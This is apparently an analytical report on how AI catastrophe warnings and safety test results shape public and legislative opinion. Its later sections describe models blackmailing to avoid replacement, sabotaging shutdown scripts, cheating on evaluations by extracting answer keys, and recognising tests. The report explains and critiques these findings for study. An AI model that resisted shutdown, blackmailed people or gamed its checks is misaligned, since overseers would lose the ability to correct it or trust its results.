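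The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. These increases are 6% or 7% of the scale's length, similar to the shifts in policy preferences that Lee found among officials who read one sentence of expert evidence. The size of the effect varied with how the researchers asked. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, about 3% of the scale's length, and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

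Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the criticism that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. The editors of *Nature* made this criticism in June 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses their position at length. If they were right, people who read the catastrophe headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

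Headlines warning of catastrophe mostly did not distract respondents from AI's present harms. In the first study, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The increase in the third study was 0.12 points and was not significant after correction. The second study came closest to showing distraction. The headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third study, with 4,800 people, found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction. This reversal in a larger study is a good reason to suspect that the second study's result was due to chance, although only the second study included Britons.

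Every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, but people rated the two about equal in impact if they occurred. Taken literally, the ratings make little sense, because human extinction would be worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps people interpreted "impact" loosely, or rated the impact of a catastrophe lower because they didn't believe one would happen.

In the 2025 survey by Rethink Priorities, people who agreed that AI poses severe dangers also tended to agree with concerns about bias and privacy, which fits the finding that people can worry about both. But dividing attention between two concerns is harder for a legislative committee than for a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show how the warnings affect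 funding or regulators' attention.

### Arguments, experts and an hour of discussion

A headline combines a claim with the authority of its source. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2024) tested arguments individually. In the main round, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated again. Afterwards, 20% gave a higher figure, 15% a lower one and 65% the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time, so there is some doubt about even the direction of the effect.

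One of the eleven texts was a control. Grace introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the other texts but more than two of the real arguments, and readers rated it the third most compelling. Grace regards this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument. Only about 45 people read each text, so the ranking is too noisy to prove that. However, the control's effect does suggest that part of any before-and-after shift comes from the exercise rather than the argument.

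The text about expert opinion did worst of all, and a reader gave a good explanation in a comment under the post. The text mentioned 5% as an example of the probability that experts give to extinction, while the median participant had started at 11% and the average was 24%. Someone at 11% who learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. On this account, participants listened to the experts and found them less alarmed than themselves. The Center for AI Safety's statement, which consists of experts' signatures, avoids this problem because it gives no number.

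Counterarguments made a large difference. In an early round of 40 people, Grace listed objections below each argument, and 21 participants lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When she removed the objections, the overall movement was slightly upward. She calls the polls "small and scrappy" and did not check them carefully for errors, but the contrast matters because warnings outside experiments rarely go unanswered for long.

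The audience at the Harvard talk of March 2026 also heard objections, but its estimates of the risk still rose. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then presented counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for the rest of the time. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by about 6 points. The median rose much more because people chose among seven bands, and the median answer moved up one band, a difference of 20 points. Unlike Grace's participants, this self-selected audience heard the speaker reply to each objection, which may be why the objections did not lower estimates.

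Estimates rose less among people who already knew more about the subject. The average increase was 12 points for those who had heard a little about it before, 10 for those who had heard a moderate amount, and 3 for those who had heard a great deal. The well-informed people did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, which counts against the usual explanation that they had already raised their estimates. Either the effect of hearing such arguments fades, or people who keep reading find counterarguments that cancel it, or the newcomers who attend such a talk are unusually worried to begin with. A follow-up survey a few months later would help distinguish these explanations.

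### Do warnings fail to mobilise people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings about extinction have produced no public pressure for regulation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for campaigning bodies (the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations) and want a public movement, so they are not neutral about tactics. But they also write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they would not have wished to find that those warnings failed with others.

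Their main evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

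Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The result fits the polls on jobs, and there is no reason to doubt that these three messages about extinction did badly against the others.

The implications are less clear. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. There was no control group without a message, and nobody actually signed anything. The wording of individual messages also matters a good deal. One line about an AI therapist lowered the average score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero, about the middle of the scale. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, scored higher than inequality and mental health,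 which are present-day problems. Even the winning theme may not mobilise many people. In focus groups, people who cared about losing their jobs rarely saw it as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

"Concrete" in the paper's title means near-term harms that people can picture, not technical evidence. None of the six themes consists of test results, and a message that AI will take people's jobs can be as speculative as one about extinction. The paper therefore doesn't show whether a safety test result would be more effective than a warning.

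Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weakness of extinction messages: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that they cannot relate to their own lives. They admit that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect responses to AI specifically. The first fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results. A defensive reaction should have led participants who read about catastrophe to dismiss it, but they rated it as a more serious possibility. The third does not easily explain worry about jobs, much of which seems to be on other people's behalf. In June 2025 only 35% of American workers told YouGov that they were concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI, about the same as in 2023, whereas 56% of adults had told Quinnipiac that April that AI would reduce job opportunities in general.

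Trippenbach and colleagues also use worldwide Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but from a very low base, and the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November barely raised them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero despite the warnings until August 2025, when they rose along with a surge in searches for "AI suicide" after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

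The search data are suggestive, but Google's tool scales every line on a chart to the highest point, so one big surge flattens everything else and "near zero" may still be a lot of searches. Few people who read about the statement would have searched for "AI extinction"; they might have looked up Geoffrey Hinton instead. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and limited.

The claim that warnings fail to mobilise the public therefore holds up fairly well, at least for the broad public up to 2025. It is a weaker basis for judging whether the letters were worth writing, because nobody knows how much attention extinction would have received without them, and a letter can have an effect without a mass movement. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by the time of the Bletchley summit, the subject had come up in both the White House and Downing Street.

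### Belief without priority

The rival reading is that warnings change what people believe about AI but leave it far down their list of priorities. There is strong support for the claim that AI remains a low priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine The Argument, Jain (2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

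A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2% thought it likely and named AI. That is about 7% of the voters who expect extinction, compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else. Allowing for rounding and sampling error, voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

Americans and Europeans both ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment in a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). In YouGov's April 2023 polling, more Americans worried about each of at least four other possible causes of extinction than about AI.

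One explanation is that many people don't quite mean what they tell pollsters. The commenter under Grace's post argues this, saying that the world would look rather different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. The jump from "not at all likely" to a median of 15% when Rethink Priorities changed its answer format also suggests that answers may not reflect firm beliefs. Another possibility is that people do believe in the risk but see nothing that they or any politician could do about it, so naming AI as a top issue would be pointless. The polls don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a campaigner with a credible policy could persuade people who think nothing can be done, but not people who don't really believe in the risk.

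The claim about belief has weaker support than the claim about priorities. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised concern within minutes, and the Harvard audience changed its views within about an hour. If such effects lasted and added up, two years of warnings should have raised national concern about extinction, but the YouGov figure was lower in June 2025 than in April 2023. The simplest explanation of these results is that a warning changes beliefs slightly and briefly, and that other news and counterarguments gradually cancel the effect.

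The evidence also does not rule out that warnings can change priorities. At Harvard, the share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but the question did not make them choose between AI and other issues. Hoes and Gilardi's early studies came closer to measuring priorities by including questions about signing a petition and the importance of other societal issues, though their article concentrates on ratings of risk. A better test would show a warning to a randomly chosen group of participants and then ask all participants, a month later, to rank AI against other issues.

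## Laboratory test results reach lay readers, 2023 to 2026

One test result reached newspaper readers in 2023, though that year's open letters contained none. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-4 that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. It posed as a blind person so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The New York Times later retold the story in "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and that a researcher did the browsing, because the model had no web access. People who repeat the story often omit both facts. OpenAI has not published the prompts, so readers can't check how much help the model had with the lie.

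Better-documented tests have made the news since then. Even when testers publish the conditions along with the numbers, lay readers can mistake behaviour in a staged test for everyday behaviour, or ignore a real finding because it came from a staged test.

### The blackmail tests

Anthropic described the best-known case in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025. Testers told the model it was an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

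The figure that most coverage repeated, 84%, is the share of rollouts, or complete runs through a scenario, in which the model attempted blackmail. Testers run the same scenario many times because a model's output is partly random. The 84% comes from a version in which the emails said that the new system shared the model's values and was more capable. Blackmail was more frequent when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

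Anthropic's testers had deliberately left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Given other options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. In the same system card, Anthropic calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models, and reports no sign of them in ordinary contexts. This is consistent with the 84% blackmail rate, which comes from a scenario the testers had already found to produce blackmail, while "rare" describes the whole range of situations they tested. Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

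Later that year, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues, extended the test to 16 leading models. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, which accompanies a live replication of the experiment, summarises the results. Nearly all the models sometimes resorted to blackmail when facing replacement. The behaviour appeared under eight different goals, some opposed to each other, and many models still blackmailed when given no goal. Explicit safety instructions made blackmail less frequent but did not stop it.

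These variations show that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's model and doesn't depend on one badly worded goal. They are weaker evidence of how often it would happen outside the test, because the researchers still compressed the timeline and wrote the prompts so that harm looked like the only workable choice. CivAI acknowledges that these exact scenarios are unlikely in real use.

### What the headlines kept

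Most headlines left out the test conditions. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, explained just below the headline that this was a fictional test, but the headline itself reads like a report of a real event at the company. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* went further by naming the model's creators as the target, when the only person it threatened was a character in invented emails. The article itself described the fictional company correctly.

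Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has a more defensible headline, because a demonstration can establish an ability. Notebookcheck printed the 84% figure but put "when trapped in a self-preservation dilemma" before it, which limits the claim to the model's behaviour in that situation rather than its usual behaviour.

PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline without mentioning that it came from one artificial scenario, though the article said the number "requires context". The headline also said that an independent safety researcher had found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model. That finding came from the testing organisation Apollo Research, which had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it. The public never used that version. Anthropic attributes Apollo's results largely, though not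 entirely, to the early version's readiness to obey harmful instructions, a fault it says it mostly corrected before release.

People who saw only the headlines would have had little reason to suspect that the company was invented, a fact the articles disclosed.

### What critics say about staged scenarios

Summerfield and his eleven co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They compare research on scheming (an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend) to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and the researchers took this as evidence of grammar without asking how often she made meaningless combinations. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee and found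 that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

The corresponding worry about AI is that testers prompt the behaviour they report. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). The blackmail study shows capability, but they argue that it gives little information about propensity because its scenario closed off other ways to meet the goal and put strong pressure on the model, as described in the study's own supplementary material. They also object to describing a model as "willing" to cause harm. Playing a harmful role convincingly in a test does not show how a model would behave elsewhere.

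Their most useful suggestion is a control condition with a harmless story. For example, a model could be instructed to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If its answers alternate between the two desserts as often as they alternate between finishing a task and allowing a shutdown, the shutdown result may reflect a general difficulty with conflicting instructions rather than anything like self-preservation. The control would help explain the behaviour but wouldn't make it harmless, because an operator who can't switch off a system has the same problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more for the remedy, since clearer instructions might fix a difficulty with conflicting ones.

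Later tests give each side some support. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal, and they added that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But a team at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz left such language out and still found high rates of a related behaviour. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system with which it had a positive history. This weakens the objection that such behaviour depends on prompts that stress a goal, although these rates, too, were measured within an experimental scenario.

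Summerfield and colleagues say that they don't want to dismiss scheming or the possibility of existential risk, and that they ask for better methods because they take those risks seriously. A legislator who cited their paper as proof that the blackmail tests were meaningless would be misreading it about as badly as the headline writers misread the system card.

### The shutdown test

In May 2025 another research group, Palisade Research, published a simpler test, which TechRepublic described in *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. Each model had to solve a series of basic maths problems. After the third, a warning appeared that the machine would shut down when the model requested the next one. The instructions told the model to allow the shutdown. In 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script 12 times, o3 7 times and o4-mini once,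 while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI never did.

All three OpenAI models interfered more often when they were not instructed to allow the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary* reports that, without that instruction, sabotage rose from zero to 3 in 100 runs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from zero to 9 in 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

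Live Science's headline said that OpenAI's "smartest" AI model "was explicitly told to shut down" and that "it refused". This describes 7 runs of o3 and omits the other 93. It also suggests a single clear order, but the model had conflicting instructions to complete the problems and to let the machine shut down. After sabotaging the shutdown script, the models kept working until they had solved every problem, which fits a drive to finish the task at least as well as a wish to survive.

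Palisade later tried to remove the conflict by telling models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The stricter wording mostly reduced the resistance but did not end it, and the resistance rate of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* raises the possibility of a new "survival drive". In the article, the researchers say that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions are possible explanations but can't be the whole story. Readers who remembered from May that Grok always obeyed could have wrongly assumed that this was also true of Grok 4.

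### From a rate in a test to a rate in use

To estimate from a test rate how often people would encounter the behaviour in ordinary use, a reader needs a second number:

rate in use = chance that the scenario arises × rate within the scenario

If one office task in a million resembled the blackmail scenario closely enough to produce the same 84% rate, the model would attempt blackmail 0.84 times per million tasks. (The one-in-a-million figure is invented, because nobody has published a real one.) At five million tasks a day, that would be about four attempts daily. If only one task in a billion matched, there would be about one attempt every eight months.

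How likely the scenario is therefore matters far more than whether the rate within it is 84% or 70%. The blackmail scenario is unlikely, because the model must have access to email, news that it will be replaced, a damaging secret about the person responsible and no other way to prevent this. People stop models midway through a task much more often, so the 7% for o3 may be a better guide to everyday use than the 84% for Claude Opus 4.

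Running the same scenario thousands of times gives a more exact rate for one invented company and one set of emails, but a second company with different emails might produce a very different rate. The 16 models and eight goals in *Agentic Misalignment* therefore add more than extra identical runs would have.

A scenario also becomes more likely to arise as companies give AI systems more access and let them work longer without supervision, and a hostile user can create one on purpose. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4's overall propensity to misbehave to be comparable to that of earlier models, but expected people to use it with more powerful tools, which implied some increase in risk. A model can also misbehave in many scenarios besides the one in the news, and the total rate of misbehavior in use is the sum over all of them.

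### Ten attempts, or three hundred

In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports whether Anthropic's model could take over a simulated corporate network when given access and told to attack it. The takeover required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

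Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could be much lower or higher. The table shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the results of the shutdown and network tests. The ranges come from a standard calculation that assumes the attempts are independent and uses the same 95% confidence level as the margin of error in an opinion poll.

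| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 sabotages the shutdown script | 7 of 100 | about 3% to 14% |
| codex-mini sabotages the shutdown script | 12 of 100 | about 7% to 20% |
| Mythos Preview takes over the network | 3 of 10 | about 11% to 60% |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview takes over the network | 6 of 10 | about 31% to 83% |

The ranges for o3 and codex-mini overlap heavily, so the test doesn't establish which is more prone to sabotage. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, but its lead over the earlier version could also be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had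 failed to complete.

The exact success rate hardly matters for some purposes. A capability test is meant to show whether a system can do something, and one genuine success is enough. A single failure also matters less to an attacker who can try again. At a true rate of 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, and even at 11% the chance is 44%. These figures assume that nobody notices the failures.

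AISI states that its simulated networks had no active defenders, who might have noticed the attacks, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the results may understate the model's ability, because performance was still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. A higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

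Journalists reported this evaluation in opposite ways. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, led with the uncertainty about well-defended systems. Both facts are in AISI's report, and neither headline is false. A reader who saw only one of the articles would have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it was.

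A system that behaves well in all of 300 test runs may still misbehave occasionally. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would get through 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a rate of about 1%. A system that fails once in a thousand runs on average would get through all 300 without a failure about 74% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. For the models that never sabotaged Palisade's script in 100 runs, that limit is about 3%, so their true rates may be no different from that of o4-mini, which sabotaged it once.

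### One model, three scores

The ranges above account only for chance. Disagreement about what counts as a success can matter much more. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR gives a model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled human. It then estimates how long a task the model can complete half of the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing work that takes a person ten hours. The name could be misread to mean that the model can run for ten hours without stopping, a mistake that eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects for its readers.

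GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted interim answers containing code that revealed what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
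|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts relies on an assumption that could be wrong. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting them as successes assumes that finding the answer key is equivalent to doing the work. Discarding them assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. It also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

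METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A careless reader could accurately quote the 11-hour figure to argue that progress had stalled, or the 270-hour figure to argue that it had exploded. Transformer's headline, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, avoids both mistakes by focusing on the cheating, which is the more reliable finding.

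The same problem arose before METR's test, in a study of AI systems playing chess against a strong program. In 74% of games, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board, which is plainly cheating. But Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks. The researchers reasoned that the system might be trying to confuse its opponent, but some of those may just have been bad moves.

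### Do lay readers understand the results?

There is little research on this question, and most of it relies on asking people whether they understand instead of testing their understanding. Much of it concerns model cards, the short technical summaries from which system cards developed.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) reports interviews with people who might use model cards. One interviewee said that people without training in machine learning don't necessarily know what to look for or what questions to ask. Another found the cards more like the summary of an academic paper than a general explanation. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found longer versions of a model card less understandable than a short one. According to Axios, the system card for Claude Opus 4 is 120 pages long, so a lay reader has a lot to search through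 to find out what the 84% refers to.

Safety scores can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In one table, Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4 a safety score of 88% for handling malicious coding requests. The score is an average over three sets of problems, including harmless requests that the model should not refuse, so a reader who infers that the model helps criminals 12% of the time may be counting excessive caution as harm. The score also leaves out additional protections that Anthropic says bring it close to 100%. Conversely, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) notes that a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on a test of offensive hacking.

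Simpler formats may help people get some information quickly. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), researchers showed interviewees prototype labels for AI models with colour-coded ratings. One called them "informative at a glance", but two questioned whether such metrics capture what using a model is like, and the interviewees disagreed about whom the labels were for. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark developed for the industry consortium MLCommons, acknowledges similar problems. The risks it lists include users misunderstanding the benchmark's scope and being unable to connect its scores with a system's likely behaviour in the real world. One remedy it lists is a public statement that the benchmark is not a tool for consumers.

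The dashboard study asked 21 people to explore a website of AI risk scores. Twenty agreed that they understood what a score represented, and 17 agreed that they could tell whether the site was showing a worst case or an average. These answers are encouraging, but the researchers caution that they measure self-reported understanding, not performance. Someone who wrongly believes that a model blackmails people in 84% of ordinary conversations would also agree that they understand the number.

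*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that prominent benchmarks mislead the public into thinking that AI systems are becoming more human-like, and that they make policymakers and journalists feel unable to contribute. The conflicting coverage of a single evaluation makes this somewhat plausible, but the paper doesn't measure what anyone came to believe.

No published study appears to have tested whether lay readers can correctly interpret a percentage from an AI safety test. Researchers could easily do this by showing people the 84% blackmail rate with and without a description of the test scenario, then asking how often they think the model blackmails people in normal use.

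No published randomised experiment seems to compare real safety test results with speculative warnings, so nobody can say which changes more minds. The closest studies vary something else. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) covers one round of messages that relied on chief executives' warnings and another rewritten after the Hugging Face incident. But that incident was not a test result, and comparing successive rounds gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to messages.

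*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more careful experiment, led by Tabi Ward. The 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition, which focused either on an individual victim or on statistics showing the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

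If this extends to test results, those that resemble stories will spread furthest, whatever their quality as evidence. The blackmail test, with its engineer, affair and threat, would spread further than a table of refusal rates, even when the table describes far more common situations.

### Alarm and dismissal

Whether a staged result should alarm anyone depends on the claim they are assessing. The blackmail test is nearly conclusive evidence that Claude Opus 4 can threaten blackmail on its own initiative when it has no other way to avoid replacement, but it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary office work. Suppose a reader thinks the result was certain if the model blackmails people at work, and 50% likely if it doesn't, because the testers designed the scenario to produce blackmail. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the result would raise the reader's estimate of the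 probability that the model blackmails people at work from, say, 0.1% to about 0.2%.

The same result could reasonably have more effect on a belief about future systems, such as the belief that more independent ones will sometimes harm people who stand in the way of their goals. If a reader thinks such a result is 90% likely if that belief is true and 30% likely if it is false, the ratio is 3, which raises a starting estimate of 20% to about 43%. Other readers will choose other numbers. Someone who becomes afraid of the chatbot they use at work has applied the evidence to the wrong claim, as has someone who stops worrying about future systems because the company in the test was fictional.

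Dismissing the results is the easier mistake to defend, because the tests are artificial and the testers admit it. But testers have to look for dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, so timely evidence will usually come from staged situations. Tests can also affect the outside world, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

Coverage in 2025, at least in headlines, seems to have erred more often towards alarm than reassurance. With newer models, unjustified reassurance may become the greater danger. CivAI reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 do not blackmail, but that their written reasoning shows they recognise the scenario as a test. A good result is much weaker evidence of safety when the model recognises the test. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If a safe model always passes and a dangerous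 one passes 20% of the time, a pass lowers her estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises tests and passes 95% of the time, her estimate falls only to about 9.5%.

METR considers it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have caught worse behaviour. If later models show much less bad behaviour, METR could become more concerned, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A lay reader comparing the two sets of results would probably conclude that the later models were safer.

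## Who explains the evidence, and whom people believe

Legislators rely on others to tell them whether a model that appears to cheat less is safer or only better at hiding its cheating, and Congress employs fewer people who can help than it used to. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Congress's in-house expertise, counting the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office, has fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s. Committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. Outsiders fill the gap, and nearly all of them have some stake in the answer.

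### The interpreters and their stakes

Developers know the most about their own models. They can rerun any test, and they see results that never reach a system card. But they also decide what to publish, and they can lose customers or face new rules if they publish a bad result. Some listeners suspect developers of raising alarm to advertise their products, so it isn't always obvious whether a developer is biased toward understating the risks or overstating them.

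Government institutes such as AISI do not sell models, but they usually need a developer's cooperation to test one before release. They also answer to governments that want AI investment as well as safety. Independent evaluators such as METR depend on a reputation for accuracy, which gives them a reason to publish awkward findings like the three incompatible scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also need access from developers to test new models or investigate failures, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident. A developer embarrassed by an evaluator's findings may be less willing to grant that access again.

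The International AI Safety Report reviews published research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. About a hundred experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, write it. A group that large can correct its members' enthusiasms, but it has to agree on wording, and a long review can't keep up with models that developers replace every few months. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so sceptics may not consider him neutral.

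Journalists reach far more people than the other interpreters do, but have the least time to check what they report. They rely on them for material, and their need for readers helps explain the blackmail headlines.

### Briefings and demonstrations for lawmakers

Some research groups present the evidence to legislators in person. Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown test, says in an appeal for donations that it briefed dozens of policymakers in a year, including members of Congress and executive-branch officials, and set up a full-time presence in Washington. It says officials valued its explanations of other people's research as well as its own, because the officials had not heard of many central results. Its examples are METR's trend in time horizons and the written reasoning of models that Apollo Research had tested for scheming.

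The appeal also reports that Representative Scott Perry used Palisade's findings in a House hearing, where he said that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. If he meant the shutdown test, "on occasion" fairly describes 7 or 12 sabotaged runs in 100. But his remark leaves out that the models had conflicting instructions. Palisade also offers a less dramatic explanation than a machine with private aims, which is that training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt.

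Palisade concedes in the same document that current behavioural research mostly yields "existence proofs", which show that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions. That describes demonstrations accurately, but it is not known whether the officials were told this as plainly as the donors were.

When Palisade wrote the appeal, it had about seven months of funding left and a fund had offered to match donations up to $1,133,000, so it had a reason to make its influence sound large. It also exists to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so evidence that those risks were small would undercut its purpose. It planned to help policymakers draft proposals in advance for "when the situation demands it", much like the advocates Kingdon describes, who keep a solution ready until a problem turns up.

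The people and organizations that explain the evidence also help each other. Palisade says it prepared Nate Soares for interviews about his book, regularly advises the technology critic Tristan Harris, and helped the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a presentation for a member of Congress. This is not improper, but a legislator who hears the same point from Harris, Soares and Palisade would be wrong to count them as three independent sources.

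CivAI presents its evidence through live software instead of papers. It claims to have given more than 100 briefings since 2023 and describes its evidence as "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports on a session for legislative staff in Sacramento. CivAI's founders showed simulated phishing emails, invented news stories, and convincing copies of the face and voice of Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic state Assembly member who had agreed to take part.

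The demonstration is very strong evidence that public tools can clone a politician's voice. Lowenthal went further, calling the session "a wake-up call for policymakers" and saying that regulation was falling far behind. The demonstration couldn't establish that, because it didn't measure how often criminals use such tools or how well existing law deals with them. The founders say they don't pitch any specific policy, though the campaigning group Common Cause California co-sponsored the event. Lowenthal already sat on the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, and nobody recorded his views beforehand, so his praise is weak evidence that the session changed his mind.

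Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, has used CivAI's tool with election officials. His theory of why it works is that "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." This fits Ward's finding that stories about individuals raise concern more than statistics do. On his account, people are persuaded by seeing themselves as the victim, which adds nothing to the evidence that the tools exist.

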